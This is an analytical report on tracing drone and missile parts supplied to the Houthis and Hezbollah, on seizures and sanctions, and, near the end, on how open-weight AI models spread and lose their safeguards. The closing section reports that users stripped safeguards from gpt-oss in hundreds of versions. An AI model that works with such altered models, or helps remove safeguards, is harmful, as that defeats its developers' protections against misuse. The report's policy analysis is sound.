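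To find out where the assembler was, CAR compared the drones with earlier finds. The Qasef-1 looked almost identical to drones of Iran's Ababil family, and its serial numbers began with the same digits. Its gyroscopes, which sense the aircraft's angle in flight, were the same type as one from an Iranian Ababil-3 that Islamic State fighters had captured in Iraq and put on display. CAR also described that gyroscope's serial number, 2301, as close in sequence to those from Yemen, which is a little generous because the Yemeni numbers run from 1233 to 2218. The matching gyroscope type, drone design and serial prefix are stronger evidence.

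The team can then send the maker a trace request, which asks when it sold the item and to whom. CAR wrote to the Chinese company whose brand was on the damaged engine and received a reply in under two weeks. The company kept contact details for its official dealers but had no record of serial numbers and could not record every end user. Its engines were sold in ordinary online shops, and it suspected that this one was counterfeit. CAR could not trace the engine any further. The trace of a chip from a later drone also stopped at its maker, the European company STMicroelectronics, which confirmed that the chip was genuine and that it had shipped in October or November 2009 but had not recorded the recipient.

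If the maker has records, investigators ask the first buyer the same questions, then the next, until somebody can't or won't answer. They got further with a German engine from a Sammad, the Houthis' longer-range drone. Somebody had ground off the serial number, and the maker told CAR that it had too little information to identify the sale. The UN Panel recovered the number, which belonged to a shipment of 21 engines that the maker had exported to a company in Athens in June 2015. From there the engines had gone to a company in Iran, in violation of German law. Emirati forces captured the drone in Yemen three years later. The chain shows that the engine passed through Iran, but it includes no documented link between the Iranian company and the Houthis.

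Conflict Armament Research (CAR) concluded in 2017 that Iran had made the Qasef-1 drones and sent them to Yemen in batches. That claim holds up well for the drones CAR opened, but not for every Qasef-1. In July 2018 the Emirates showed CAR an eighth, with mostly the same engine and electronics but a crude body, partly of hand-moulded fibreglass. CAR suspects that the Houthis made the body themselves, since it is the largest part of the drone and the hardest to smuggle.

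Drones stay fairly recognisable after someone has altered them. Investigators could still recognise the eighth drone, and the German engine without its number, but only because the alterations left other factory-made parts or traces of the original marking in place. A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one AI model descends from another, may have to work even when someone has changed every weight in the model.

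### Iranian labels on foreign parts

The largest published collection of parts comes from seizures in the Red Sea. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone components from cargoes seized in 2024 and 2025, although a passage of the study quoted in The Jerusalem Post attributes all of them to the dhow seizure of June 2025. The components belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile.

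CAR could link only 5% of these parts to Iranian production, though the true share may be higher. The brands on the parts belong to companies with headquarters in at least 16 countries and territories, from China and the United States to Ireland and Ukraine. AlTaher, in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*, writes of Iran and 16 others, but CAR's list of 16 includes Iran. A brand's headquarters doesn't prove where a part was made, because a German company may make its chips in Asia, and CAR has found that some of the components are counterfeit.

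The labels with the missiles' Iranian names are much better evidence of Iran's involvement than the origin of the cargo's parts, which would suggest that Iran had little to do with it. The labels carried codes that showed which weapon each part belonged to, such as 358, Iran's designation for a missile that the Houthis call the Saqr. The codes follow standard patterns, and CAR thinks they were probably there to help the Houthis put the weapons together. Rob Hunter-Perkins, CAR's head of research, called the consignments "DIY kits".

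A brand identifies the company that made a part or claims to have made it, while a label added later is evidence about whoever handled the part after the sale. Conflict Armament Research has used the same reasoning in north-east Syria. After three Islamic State prison breaks, it found the same distinctive mark on many different weapons and inferred that they had once had the same holder. It believes that holder was the Syrian National Army, a rebel coalition.

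It is much more likely that Iranian suppliers packed the kits than that someone faked the labels. Labels are easier to fake than the inside of a gyroscope, and the Houthis' Yemeni opponents had custody of the cargo. But a forger would have needed a great deal of work and knowledge to invent consistent codes for a dozen weapon systems, some of which CAR had never seen in Houthi hands. Investigators can't tell from the labels who sold Iran the foreign components, which CAR was still tracing when it published the study in May 2026.

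### What a date code can prove

On 22 April 2023 Ukrainian security forces recovered an Iranian Shahed-136 that Russia had launched at eastern Ukraine. Ten days later a team from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined the drone and found a common type of voltage converter inside. CAR's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) reports that, according to the converter's markings, a company in China had made it between 9 and 15 January 2023.

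The drone therefore came down fewer than fifteen weeks after the converter was made. In that time somebody bought the converter and built it into the drone, and Russia launched it. The converter was the first part CAR had seen with a date later than Russia's first use of Iranian drones. This drone therefore could not have come from old Iranian stock, a possibility that earlier parts had left open, but a single example cannot establish how many other drones were new.

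The date also shows roughly how fast a government would have to act. If parts take about three months to get from factory to battlefield, an official who spends a year building a case against one buyer will probably be too late to stop the parts that prompted it. The official would also have little to start from, because anyone can buy the converter, and its markings identified the maker and the week it was made but not the buyer.

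CAR learned more by comparing wrecks. In July 2023 it examined the remains of two drones of the same type and found that their design and components differed enough from earlier, Iranian-made ones for it to conclude that Russia had begun making its own version. Its investigators could make this comparison only because they had a record of the earlier drones.

### A buyer with a name

Investigators got much further with Hezbollah's purchasing network in Europe, although wreckage played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. On the night of 11 October 2024, a Hezbollah drone hit a retirement home in Herzliya, near Tel Aviv, and exploded without hurting anyone. The Century Foundation writes that the authorities identified the network only after Israeli investigators recovered the engine and traced it through the supply chain.

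The Herzliya engine cannot have exposed the network's central buyer, a Lebanese man named Fadel Zehri. German police arrested him on 14 July 2024, almost three months before the strike, according to the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office's *A Suspected Member of the Foreign Terrorist Organisation ‘Hizb Allah’ (Hezbollah) Arrested* (2024). JURIST's *Spain authorities arrest suspected Hezbollah members in joint operation with Germany* (2024) reports that the case began in Spain, where the Guardia Civil noticed companies run by Lebanese nationals buying large quantities of engines, propellers and guidance components. Other wreckage may still have helped at that stage. ABC News' *Spain and Germany arrest 4 people for supplying Hezbollah with parts* reports that when the Spanish authorities announced the arrests, they said investigators had identified the network's parts in drones Hezbollah had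 used since October 2023.

It did make the case against him more serious. The arrest warrant accused him of belonging to Hezbollah and buying drone parts for it. The later indictment added 47 counts of breaking foreign trade law and one of aiding attempted murder. According to the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office's *Indictment Filed Against a Suspected Member of the Foreign Terrorist Organisation* (2025), Zehri bought the engine in the Herzliya drone and another that Hezbollah put in a drone aimed at Israel, and spent almost €1.4 million in all on goods that included more than 2,000 engines, 600 propellers and nearly 11 tonnes of resin. Prosecutors matched two of those engines to particular drones.

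Estimates of how many drones this would have made vary widely. The court found that Zehri had delivered material for more than 300 explosive drones, according to The Times of Israel's *Germany jails Lebanese-born man for supplying Hezbollah with drone equipment*. The Century Foundation reports that Spanish and German investigators believe he bought enough for 1,500 to 2,000. Assigning nearly every engine to a drone would give roughly the higher figure, which is probably closer to the maximum possible than to the number Hezbollah built.

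In March 2026 the court in Celle sentenced him to about six and a half years in prison for supporting Hezbollah, aiding attempted murder and breaking EU embargo rules, according to Ynet's news report *Germany*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years, but the court gave him less partly because he had admitted some of the offences.

This trace worked better than the one from the Qasef-1 engine mainly because the police already had a suspect and a list of his purchases to check the engine against. They could also demand documents from companies and banks, which CAR can only request. With only the wreck, they would have needed the maker or a dealer to remember one engine among thousands.

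### Tracing and attribution

*Attribution* means showing who is responsible for a transfer or an act, and it takes more than tracing a part. A part can identify its maker, and matching parts put together in the same way suggest a common assembler. To show that a government decided to supply or launch a drone, investigators need other evidence, such as shipping documents, intercepted messages, a flight path or a confession.

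The attack on Abqaiq, a Saudi oil-processing site, shows how wide the gap can be between tracing a drone part and proving who launched the drone. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the site and briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil output. The Houthis claimed the attack, and Iran denied taking part. Investigators found gyroscopes in the drones marked V9, a close relative of the V10 type from the Qasef-1.

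In early 2020 the UN Panel and CAR both published findings on these gyroscopes, which Gambrell (2020) compared in *Devices found in missiles, Yemen drones link Iran to attacks*. The Panel's experts had seen another V9 in the wreck of an Iranian drone that the American military recovered in Afghanistan in 2016, and there was a similar device in a cruise missile that the US Navy had seized on its way to Yemen. Yet the Panel wrote only that the gyroscope's manufacturer "remains unknown". CAR, citing drone experts, said that nobody had observed such gyroscopes in any drones except those made by Iran. Jonah Leff of CAR told Gambrell that finding one in a Houthi drone suggested that Iran had supplied the material.

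The two positions are compatible. The gyroscopes bear no maker's name, so there was no company to send a trace request to, and the Panel did not name one. CAR inferred their source from where they had and had not turned up. The strength of that inference depends on how many drones from other countries the experts had opened. It seems sound enough here, because the gyroscopes are distinctive and kept appearing in Iranian drones and almost nowhere else, so Iran very probably supplied them.

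But that would not settle who attacked Abqaiq. Iran could have launched the drones itself or given them to the Houthis or an Iraqi militia, and the gyroscopes would be the same in each case. Leff acknowledged a similar limit when he said that CAR knew less about who was trafficking the parts into Yemen. Even a document proving that Iran sent the drones to an ally would not show that Iran chose the target.

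The clue may also be becoming less useful. The Century Foundation reported in 2026 that buyers could increasingly get such gyroscopes from Asian manufacturers. If copies become common, finding one in a wreck will prove less than it did in 2020. Investigators therefore have to keep checking whether a feature that once pointed to one supplier still does.

Governments assign blame without waiting for this kind of proof. For years before the gyroscope findings, the United States and the Saudi-led coalition accused Iran of arming the Houthis. They can draw on secret intelligence, and they do not have to convince a judge. A public trace gives other governments evidence they can check themselves, which helps when the accused state has long relied on deniability.

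### What weakens a trace

A counterfeit part leads investigators to the wrong company. That company can often say the part is not its own, as the Chinese engine maker suspected, but the real maker remains unknown. Still, if the same fake turned up in several drones, it would link them about as well as a genuine part would.

People also remove markings. Conflict Armament Research's summary of its work on weapons seized in Bahrain between 2013 and 2018 describes a pattern of destroyed identifying marks. Grinding off a number can break the link to a sale, though the UN Panel still traced the German engine. Removed marks on many weapons are weak evidence that whoever supplied them expected someone to trace them.

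Open sale is probably a bigger obstacle than either of these. A company that sells through dealers and websites may know nothing about its customers, even if it has nothing to hide. CAR stresses that finding a company's parts in a drone does not imply that the company did anything wrong. Sales records can also misstate the final use. CAR found that electromagnetic brakes from a company in the European Union were used to steer Turkish-made missiles in Syria, although the record said they were for medical vehicles.

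Investigators also depend mostly on one side in a war for access to evidence. Emirati forces gave CAR its early Houthi drones, and the Emirates later helped pay for its 2020 study, along with Germany and the European Union. The UN Panel inspected goods that the Yemeni government had seized, but it could not establish official contact with the Houthi authorities or enter the territory they control. Part of CAR's argument in 2017 was that the six drones from the truck had come through Oman, a known smuggling route, and CAR relied on its Emirati sources for that claim.

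This does not make the findings false. Some of the comparison material came from people with no reason to help the Emirates, such as the Islamic State fighters who displayed the Ababil-3 gyroscope. The larger problem is that investigators rarely see the inside of a Houthi workshop, so they have to infer what the Houthis can make from cargo that never arrived and from weapons that failed to reach their targets or did not explode completely.

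### What traces have led to

Sanctions authorities can use traces to identify companies to sanction. In April 2023 CAR published evidence that the Iranian company Mado made the engines in the Shahed-136s that Russia was using. That July it identified another Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component in Russia's Iranian drones. Sarmad was not then on the sanctions lists of the United Nations, the European Union or the United States, and nobody had publicly connected it with drones. Mado is under American sanctions, but a government may base such a listing on its own intelligence as much as on CAR's reports.

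Investigators can also trace suppliers through company records, without any wreckage. In 2014, the United States sanctioned a phone business that supplied Hezbollah. Investigators had found its subsidiaries in China and the Emirates because their names were so similar to the Lebanese parent's, according to The Century Foundation.

Prosecutors usually need more evidence than a trace, and sometimes they don't need a trace at all. JNS's *Lebanese national sentenced for exporting drone parts technology to Hezbollah* reports that an American court sentenced another Lebanese man, Usama Hamade, to 42 months in prison for conspiring to export goods that included navigation equipment suitable for drones. Because the crime was the illegal export, it did not legally matter whether any of the equipment had ended up in a particular drone.

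The hardest thing to prove is often that a supplier knew what the parts were for. In June 2026 Lebanon arrested a businessman at France's request. Naharnet's *Lebanon arrests man in Hezbollah drone case* (2026) cites a judicial source who said he admitted importing electrical equipment and delivering it to someone who could be a member of Hezbollah, but denied knowing what it was for. If that account is right, investigators have identified the buyer and the recipient but may still be unable to prove a crime.

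In the Houthi cases, manufacturers answered CAR's questions, but no published account describes any of them changing how it sells its products or what records it keeps. Recording which dealer receives each serial number would be an obvious improvement. If the engine maker had done this in 2016, CAR could at least have contacted the dealer. Such records would not help with counterfeits or with dealers who keep no records themselves, but they would barely affect ordinary buyers, unlike a ban on selling such engines.

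## What seizures and sanctions have stopped

Component tracing usually begins with a weapon that has already reached its user. Interdiction stops the goods before they arrive, at sea, at a port or on land. Sanctions and export controls come earlier and aim to keep the buyer from paying or the seller from shipping. Governments have tried all of these on the Houthis for more than a decade, and the Houthis now have far better weapons than they had at the start. Nobody knows what they would have had without these measures, so neither their better weapons nor a list of seizures can settle whether the measures worked.

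### What the law allows

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in April 2015. The embargo has no end date, according to *Yemen* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. An older asset freeze and travel ban lapse unless the Council renews them each year, so the annual votes on Yemen concern those two measures and the Panel of Experts, not the embargo.

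Much of what the Houthis buy is dual-use goods, to which an arms embargo is hard to apply. In July 2026 the American representative told the Security Council that the ban covers components, technology and dual-use items used in Houthi missile and drone programmes, according to the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026), a transcript of the meeting. Even if every government accepted that reading, a customs officer inspecting a small engine would still need to know who would receive it.

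A government can search cargo in its own ports, but to board a foreign ship at sea, its navy usually needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies. The law of the sea allows navies to board ships without a nationality, and many of the dhows (traditional wooden cargo boats) that smugglers use have none. This is one reason navies catch dhows far more often than large cargo ships.

Commercial ships bound for Houthi ports are supposed to go through the UN Verification and Inspection Mechanism, whose inspectors work in Djibouti. But the Century Foundation's earlier study found that from October 2023 to May 2024, at least five large cargo ships sailed between Iran and the Houthi ports of Hodeidah and Salif without clearance. Western officials believe these ships delivered large quantities of arms, possibly including anti-ship missiles.

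Sanctions target people and companies instead of cargo. A government freezes their assets and forbids its own citizens and banks to deal with them. In January 2025 the United States went further and designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organisation, which made it a crime to knowingly give them material support. Many shipping companies responded by avoiding Houthi ports.

Export controls apply in the seller's country. The best-known list for missiles and drones belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that dates from 1987 and now has 35 members, not including Iran or China. Members agree on the list, and each enforces it through its own export laws. The strictest rules cover missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. One-way attack drones of the Iranian type carry much less, so they fall under looser rules, and many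 of their most common parts aren't on the list at all.

### The Council and dual-use parts

The Council tried to deal with ordinary parts in resolution 2801, adopted on 14 November 2025 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution required the Panel of Experts to report by 15 April 2026 on how widely dual-use components and precursor chemicals, the ingredients of explosives and rocket fuel, were being supplied to Yemen and with what effect. The Panel also had to advise on sharing information and on helping flag states stop suspect ships.

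This request for a study seems to be what remained of a stronger proposal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of 2140 Yemen Sanctions Regime for One Year* (2025), France's delegate said earlier proposals had sought tighter control of dual-use components and new measures for stopping ships. The American delegate called the absence of these measures a missed opportunity. China's delegate objected that the proposed interdictions were unclear and infringed flag states' exclusive authority over their vessels, and that certain countries would abuse them. China has an obvious interest in how other navies treat merchant ships, but the legal objection is serious, and other countries with large merchant fleets might well share it.

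The American representative gave 30 June as the date of the Panel's dual-use report, eleven weeks after the deadline, though the Panel may have submitted it to the Council's sanctions committee earlier. He urged governments to act on its recommendations and not to "file this report away until the Houthis launch the next missile". Latvia's delegate said at the same meeting that the embargo remained ineffective without full and coordinated implementation. The committee discussed a separate midterm update from the Panel on 8 May, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 2140 Committee Considers Midterm Update of Panel of Experts* (2026).

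American diplomats also pressed China directly, citing UN inspection data in June 2026 showing that more than 70% of the prohibited or restricted dual-use items seized between January 2025 and April 2026 came from China, as the United Nations (2026) reported. When the Americans raised the subject again in July, China's delegate called the accusation "completely baseless" and said his country was cautious about exporting such goods, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Secretary-General’s Reporting Mandate on Houthi Attacks in Red Sea* (2026). The figure does not show that the Chinese government approved any of the sales. The inspections also concentrate on commercial shipping, which is how Chinese goods usually travel, so the Chinese share of everything the Houthis import is probably lower.

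On 12 November 2026 the Council unanimously adopted the next renewal, resolution 2837, which extends the asset freeze and travel ban to 14 November 2027 and asks the Secretary-General to enlarge the Panel to six members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026). Anadolu's *BM Güvenlik Konseyi, Yemen'e yönelik yaptırımları 1 yıl daha uzattı* adds that Britain drafted the text and that the Council added names to the sanctions list. China and Russia voted in favour this time, perhaps because the resolution condemns the Houthis' attacks on Saudi Arabia, a country both want good relations with.

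Accounts differ on what the resolution does about parts. Utusan Malaysia's *UNSC sepakat sekat pengeluaran dron, peluru berpandu Houthi* (2026) describes the Council as moving to block the supply of dual-use components and chemicals. *Yémen : sanctions reconduites, embargo à renforcer* (2026), from the Lebanese news site Libnanews, says the Council was preparing new measures and still had to specify the controls before January 2027. Xinhua's summary mentions no new controls, so the Libnanews account is probably more accurate. If so, more than eleven years after the embargo began, the Council was still working out how to apply it to the goods the Houthis most often import.

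### Dhows, motors and containers

The first well-documented seizure came before the embargo, in January 2013, when American and Yemeni naval forces stopped a stateless dhow, the Jihan 1, off the coast of Yemen. It was carrying small arms, Katyusha rockets, portable Iranian air-defence missiles, explosives and landmine components. The crew told UN experts that they had sailed from Iran. A former Houthi smuggling coordinator later told the Century Foundation's researchers that the cargo was a fraction of what was arriving at the time. The Houthis took the capital twenty months after the seizure.

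From 2015 international navies seized between 40,000 and 50,000 weapons, many of them rifles and some rocket launchers, along with more than two million rounds of ammunition. Even so, the Houthis reportedly have enough guns to sell the surplus in Somalia and in government-held parts of Yemen. If so, the navies' efforts to keep guns from the Houthis have not made guns scarce for them.

Missile motors are a better test, because the Houthis can't make them. In January 2024 American forces boarded a dhow off the east coast of Somalia and found five motors for liquid-fuelled ballistic missiles. Two Navy SEALs drowned in the operation. Nobody had previously identified that stretch of sea as a transfer point for smugglers.

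Those five motors are the only ones captured in the war. Seven seized vessels have carried ballistic missile components, but none has carried a motor for the longer-range solid-fuel missiles, which the Houthis also fire in large numbers. Even if the Houthis have fired only two hundred ballistic missiles, the navies seized about one motor for every forty that got through. The share of imported motors seized is a little higher, since some early missiles came from the old Yemeni army's stocks. But if interdiction works well against anything, it should work well against these motors, which are large and heavy and have no known supplier but Iran. Weapons experts suspect, but can't prove, that some arrived in shipping containers.

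In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, an armed faction loyal to Yemen's government, stopped a dhow sailing from Djibouti to Salif with the largest Iranian shipment on record, an estimated 750 tonnes. They announced the seizure in July. The cargo included at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than fifty seeker heads, which help missiles find their targets, and an interceptor that Iran had unveiled only months before. It also included sixteen tonnes of fertiliser for making rocket fuel, in 800 bags. The seeker heads must have weighed far less than the fertiliser, but the Houthis would have found them much harder to replace, so the weight of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its loss harms them.

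Between July and October 2025, the authorities in Aden intercepted dozens of shipments containing prohibited dual-use items, including one of 44 containers in August. The cargo included drones, drone components and factory equipment such as computer-controlled lathes, robotic welders and machines for making circuit boards. Shippers had diverted these consignments from Hodeidah to Aden, where the government runs customs. The Panel of Experts attributed most of the recent rise in seizures to this diversion, according to *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) in The Maritime Executive, a shipping trade publication. The Panel also found that sanctions had done relatively little to limit the Houthis' ability to buy equipment.

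These two findings conflict slightly. The terrorist designation is itself a sanction, and it helped send the containers to a port where hostile officials could open them. It worked by frightening shipping companies, which have a lot to lose, rather than by stopping the buyers. Customs officers in Aden could find more without getting better at searching.

Seized goods are also hard to keep. Local lawyers have sued the Yemeni government to make customs in Aden release containers of drone parts and rocket-fuel ingredients. Many soldiers at inland checkpoints have gone unpaid for months, and local notables often intervene when the soldiers stop a truck. "We don't arrest anyone for most shipments because of the rescue network," a senior Yemeni officer said in 2024, referring to well-connected people who negotiate the release of smugglers and their cargo. Better scanners at his checkpoint would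 not solve this, because some of the people who telephone him are tribal leaders whose help his forces need against al-Qaeda and the Houthis.

### Seizures during the war of 2026

Yemeni forces have continued to report seizures since the war on Iran began. On 30 June the Giants, another government-aligned force, said they had stopped a boat at the mouth of the Red Sea as it headed for the Houthi-held coast. They detained three people and listed electronics, computer servers, satellite-navigation devices and engines among the cargo, according to *ضبط شحنة لتصنيع الطائرات المسيّرة والزوارق الانتحارية في باب المندب* (2026), from the Yemeni news site Al-Wahdawi.

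Khabar Agency's *Yemeni Naval Forces Thwart Houthi Attack and Seize Iranian Military Equipment Shipment* (2026) reported that the National Resistance's naval force said in late August it had intercepted a vessel carrying Iranian military equipment and then fought off a Houthi attack. Six days later, according to the agency's *Seized Iranian Shipment Reveals Advanced Technology for Houthi Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), the force's media arm announced that a technical inspection of a shipment seized in the Red Sea had found components for unmanned boats. Both reports may well concern the same cargo.

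In October, officials in the southern province of Shabwa announced the seizure of smuggled weapons, days after a missile attack on a security camp there killed 77 people (Mostafa, 2026, *Yemeni forces intercept Houthi weapons being smuggled from coast*). On 14 November, Khabar Agency's *Yemeni Security Forces Intercept Drone Components Bound for Houthi Militia* (2026) reported the interception of a shipment of drone components and spare parts.

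The evidence for these seizures is weaker than for the 2025 dhow, whose cargo outside experts examined. It comes mainly from the forces that made the seizures, usually through Yemeni media, and those forces want money and weapons from foreign governments. They very probably did seize something each time, because photographs and prisoners are hard to fake. But four announcements between August and November may describe only three seizures, and nobody has published a full inventory to compare with earlier cargoes.

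Goods may also have gone by air. The American representative told the Security Council that Yemen's government had accused Iran in July of bringing in equipment and experts on a flight that carried a Houthi delegation home from Tehran. The government is not neutral and its claim is unproven, but in 2016 the coalition controlled Yemen's airspace and would have stopped the aircraft from landing. Boats are easier to intercept partly because, for most of the war, the Houthis had no better way to move heavy cargo.

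### One run in thirteen

National Resistance officials, citing the crew, said that the dhow carrying the 750 tonnes had made the same journey twelve times in the previous eighteen months. If all twelve runs got through, the authorities caught one run in thirteen, or about 8%. If every load was also the same size, about 9,000 tonnes arrived for the 750 seized.

These figures depend heavily on those assumptions. Prisoners may say what their captors want to hear, and the officials who passed on the claim lead a faction that benefits from a large Houthi threat. But the claim also implies that twelve loads got past that faction's own forces, which a navy would not normally invent. The twelve may include the last voyage, in which case one run in twelve was stopped and 8,250 tonnes arrived. The weakest assumption is that the loads were equal. Dhows carry ordinary cargo too, and if the earlier loads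 averaged a tenth of the last one, only 900 tonnes arrived.

One capture is also weak evidence about the general risk. If every run has the same independent chance of capture, a boat first caught on its thirteenth run is reasonably compatible with any chance between about 0.2% and 26% (the usual 95% interval). The boat's history is also public only because somebody caught it. The calculation leaves out boats that nobody has ever stopped, which makes interdiction look more effective than it is.

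Seizing even 10% of an armed group's drone and missile supplies can help, because the group uses these weapons up. Each seeker head that a navy seizes leaves the group with one missile that it must fire without guidance or not at all. Blocking 99 out of 100 downloads of an open-weight model would achieve very little if the person with the remaining copy were willing to share it.

### Copied engines and renamed companies

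Sanctions and export controls work best when the buyer has no other supplier. The engine of the Shahed-136 drone began as a German design, but the Iranian company Mado copied it, and Chinese manufacturers now sell copies as well. While Iran depended on the original, a strict German export control could have done real damage. Today it would not affect engines made in Iran or China, and the American sanctions on Mado do not affect a Chinese company that makes a similar engine.

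The early controls still had some value, because copying an engine takes time, money and skilled people, and the copy may be less reliable than the original. But the delay ends once somebody has a working copy, and the restriction then mainly affects the original maker's legitimate customers.

Buyers can evade a sanctions listing much more easily than manufacturers can. One company that bought drone parts reopened under a new name after each listing. Registering a company takes little time or money, while officials need months to gather evidence, draft a listing and clear it with lawyers. Publishing the listing also warns the people behind the next company.

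Sanctions worked better in the case of Ali al-Wazir, a businessman with companies in China. In 2023 the authorities in Aden found drone parts in a container whose papers described the cargo as industrial equipment. Yemeni businessmen said a front company had ordered the parts from several Chinese manufacturers and shipped them with ordinary goods. In June 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned al-Wazir and his businesses for buying materials that the Houthis used to make weapons. The seizure apparently helped identify a buyer, and the sanctions gave banks and shippers a name to avoid. But at least five months passed between the seizure and the sanctions, which is longer than some parts take to reach the battlefield.

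Customs services can't make up for this by inspecting containers at anything like present rates. American authorities inspect about 3.7% of containers, and those in the European Union about 1.5%. If a network sends ten containers and inspectors choose at random, the chance that they open none of them is about 69% at the American rate and 86% at the European one. Customs officers improve their odds by picking containers that look suspicious, but even then they may find only ordinary-looking electronics. Officials in Aden could concentrate on cargo diverted from a single port, so they knew much more about the containers than officers in Rotterdam or Los Angeles normally would.

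### Delay or displacement

Supporters of interdiction can reasonably argue that it delays deliveries, raises costs and keeps a few parts scarce, even if it doesn't stop most goods. The best evidence that it raises costs is what Iran did when controls loosened. From 2016 the Saudi-led coalition halted all international flights to Sana'a, which ended direct deliveries by air, and kept tight control of Yemen's waters. Iran relied on small boats and transfers at sea. In 2023 Saudi Arabia eased its restrictions on Houthi ports as part of an informal truce, and within months large cargo ships were sailing there directly from Iran. Iran would have had little reason to switch if the small boats had worked just as well.

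The claim about scarce parts is weaker than it first appears. The Houthis can't make their own missile motors because motors are hard to build, and patrols have captured only five. The seeker heads seized on the 750-tonne dhow are stronger evidence, because losing fifty at once could ground many missiles. Outsiders don't know whether it did, because they don't know how many the Houthis had in stock.

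Critics reply that interdiction pushes groups towards making their own weapons. Iran's courses for Hamas engineers, the shift in Houthi cargoes towards production materials and the Iraqi militias' reliance on an open land border all fit that argument. But the Houthis also had other reasons to start manufacturing, including a long war and their own workshops.

The timing in Yemen only partly fits that account. If blocked imports were the main cause, weapons production should have grown fastest when the controls were tightest. Houthi workshops were visible by 2018, which fits, but the light at suspected production sites rose most sharply between 2023 and 2025, after Saudi Arabia had let containers back into Houthi ports. Cheap, plentiful parts probably increased production more in those years than any shortage of finished weapons did. Both sides can be partly right, because blocking finished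 drones encourages a group to build its own, while blocking parts makes that harder. Most items seized in 2024 and 2025 were materials for making weapons, so recent seizures are more likely to have slowed local production than to have encouraged it.

Better data could separate these effects. Seizure totals alone can't, because they rise both when smugglers send more and when patrols search harder. Navies and customs services would need to publish how many days they patrolled and how many boats and containers they searched. Opening a small random sample of containers in Aden would give a much better estimate of how much gets through than any number of searches based on tip-offs. Investigators could also compare what Houthi buyers pay for the same part, and how long they wait for it, before and after a crackdown. Prices and waiting times should rise and stay up for a while if interdiction delays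 shipments and raises costs, but recover quickly if the network finds another route.

Analysts could use drone wreckage to check whether groups respond to a crackdown on finished drones by building their own. If they do, the share of locally made bodies and parts should rise over the following year or two, and rise less where the supply of finished drones was never interrupted. Analysts could also use launch records to test whether losing scarce guidance parts limits guided missile attacks. If it does, those attacks should fall after a large loss of seekers while simple drone attacks continue. They would have to allow for truces and for the Houthis saving missiles for a bigger fight, since either could also reduce attacks.

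The American blockade of Iranian ports in 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment on interdiction, because it puts pressure on Iran's direct deliveries without closing the commercial routes from China. If it works, the Houthis should run low on guided missiles but keep most of their drones. Their strikes on Saudi Arabia are hard to interpret so far, since the Houthis may be using up missiles that arrived before the war.

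## How an open-weight model spreads after release

Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, publishes Qwen, a family of more than 460 open-weight models. Qwen is a convenient case for following a model after release because several organisations have counted its copies. The counts are about as rough as the estimates of how many boats reach the Houthis, though for different reasons.

### Copies, derivatives and resale

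Alibaba uploads the weights of its Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, and to similar sites such as ModelScope in China. Anyone can then download a copy without dealing with Alibaba. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. That comparison overstates Alibaba's lead, because the 3 billion covers every platform and the other figures cover only Hugging Face. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, roughly five times Google's total, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council. CCPIT also describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total and doesn't mention six months.

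The number of people using an open-weight model could be far below its download count, because a company's servers may download the same file every time they start. Nobody can work out from the count how many private copies exist, because someone who downloads the file once can put it on a hundred machines without any website recording it.

Derivative models are a better sign that people are doing something with Qwen. Hugging Face counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, according to Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, users added about 40,000 in seven months, more than a quarter of the total. Alibaba counts over 300,000, possibly because it includes other sites. Both counts leave out private derivatives.

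Many derivatives are several steps removed from the original developer. Unsloth, a community account, publishes compressed versions of other people's models and versions ready for fine-tuning. Hugging Face ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google. If someone fine-tunes an Unsloth version of Alibaba's Qwen and then merges the result with another model, Alibaba probably doesn't know the new model exists.

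Hosting companies rent out open-weight models that other companies developed. In its comparison of open and closed models, the research group Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, both from its developer and from Fireworks, an American host. It lists three other Chinese models through another host, Together. Customers don't need a powerful computer to use a hosted model, but the host can see their requests and so has a chance to notice misuse.

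In the last step, the model is built into a product whose users don't know which model it contains. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. Their joint report describes how a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and still concluded that much of the use was hard to track. Hiding the source of a drone engine required grinding off its serial number, while changing a model's file name may be enough to hide its source from a casual observer.

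Models from Chinese developers made up 41% of the past year's downloads, the largest share of any country, according to Hugging Face (2026). It also attributes about half of all downloads to models by individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country. If both figures covered all downloads, only about 9% would remain for American, European and all other developers, so the 41% is probably a share of a smaller total.

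### What happens to the safeguards

OpenAI took more precautions than most developers before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company delayed the release for more safety testing and, under controlled conditions, fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This was a judgement about *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

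Within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Users have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models altered in this way. Marginal risk is measured against what is already available, which grows with each release, so each developer can truthfully call the risk its model adds small, but the total increase after ten releases may be large.

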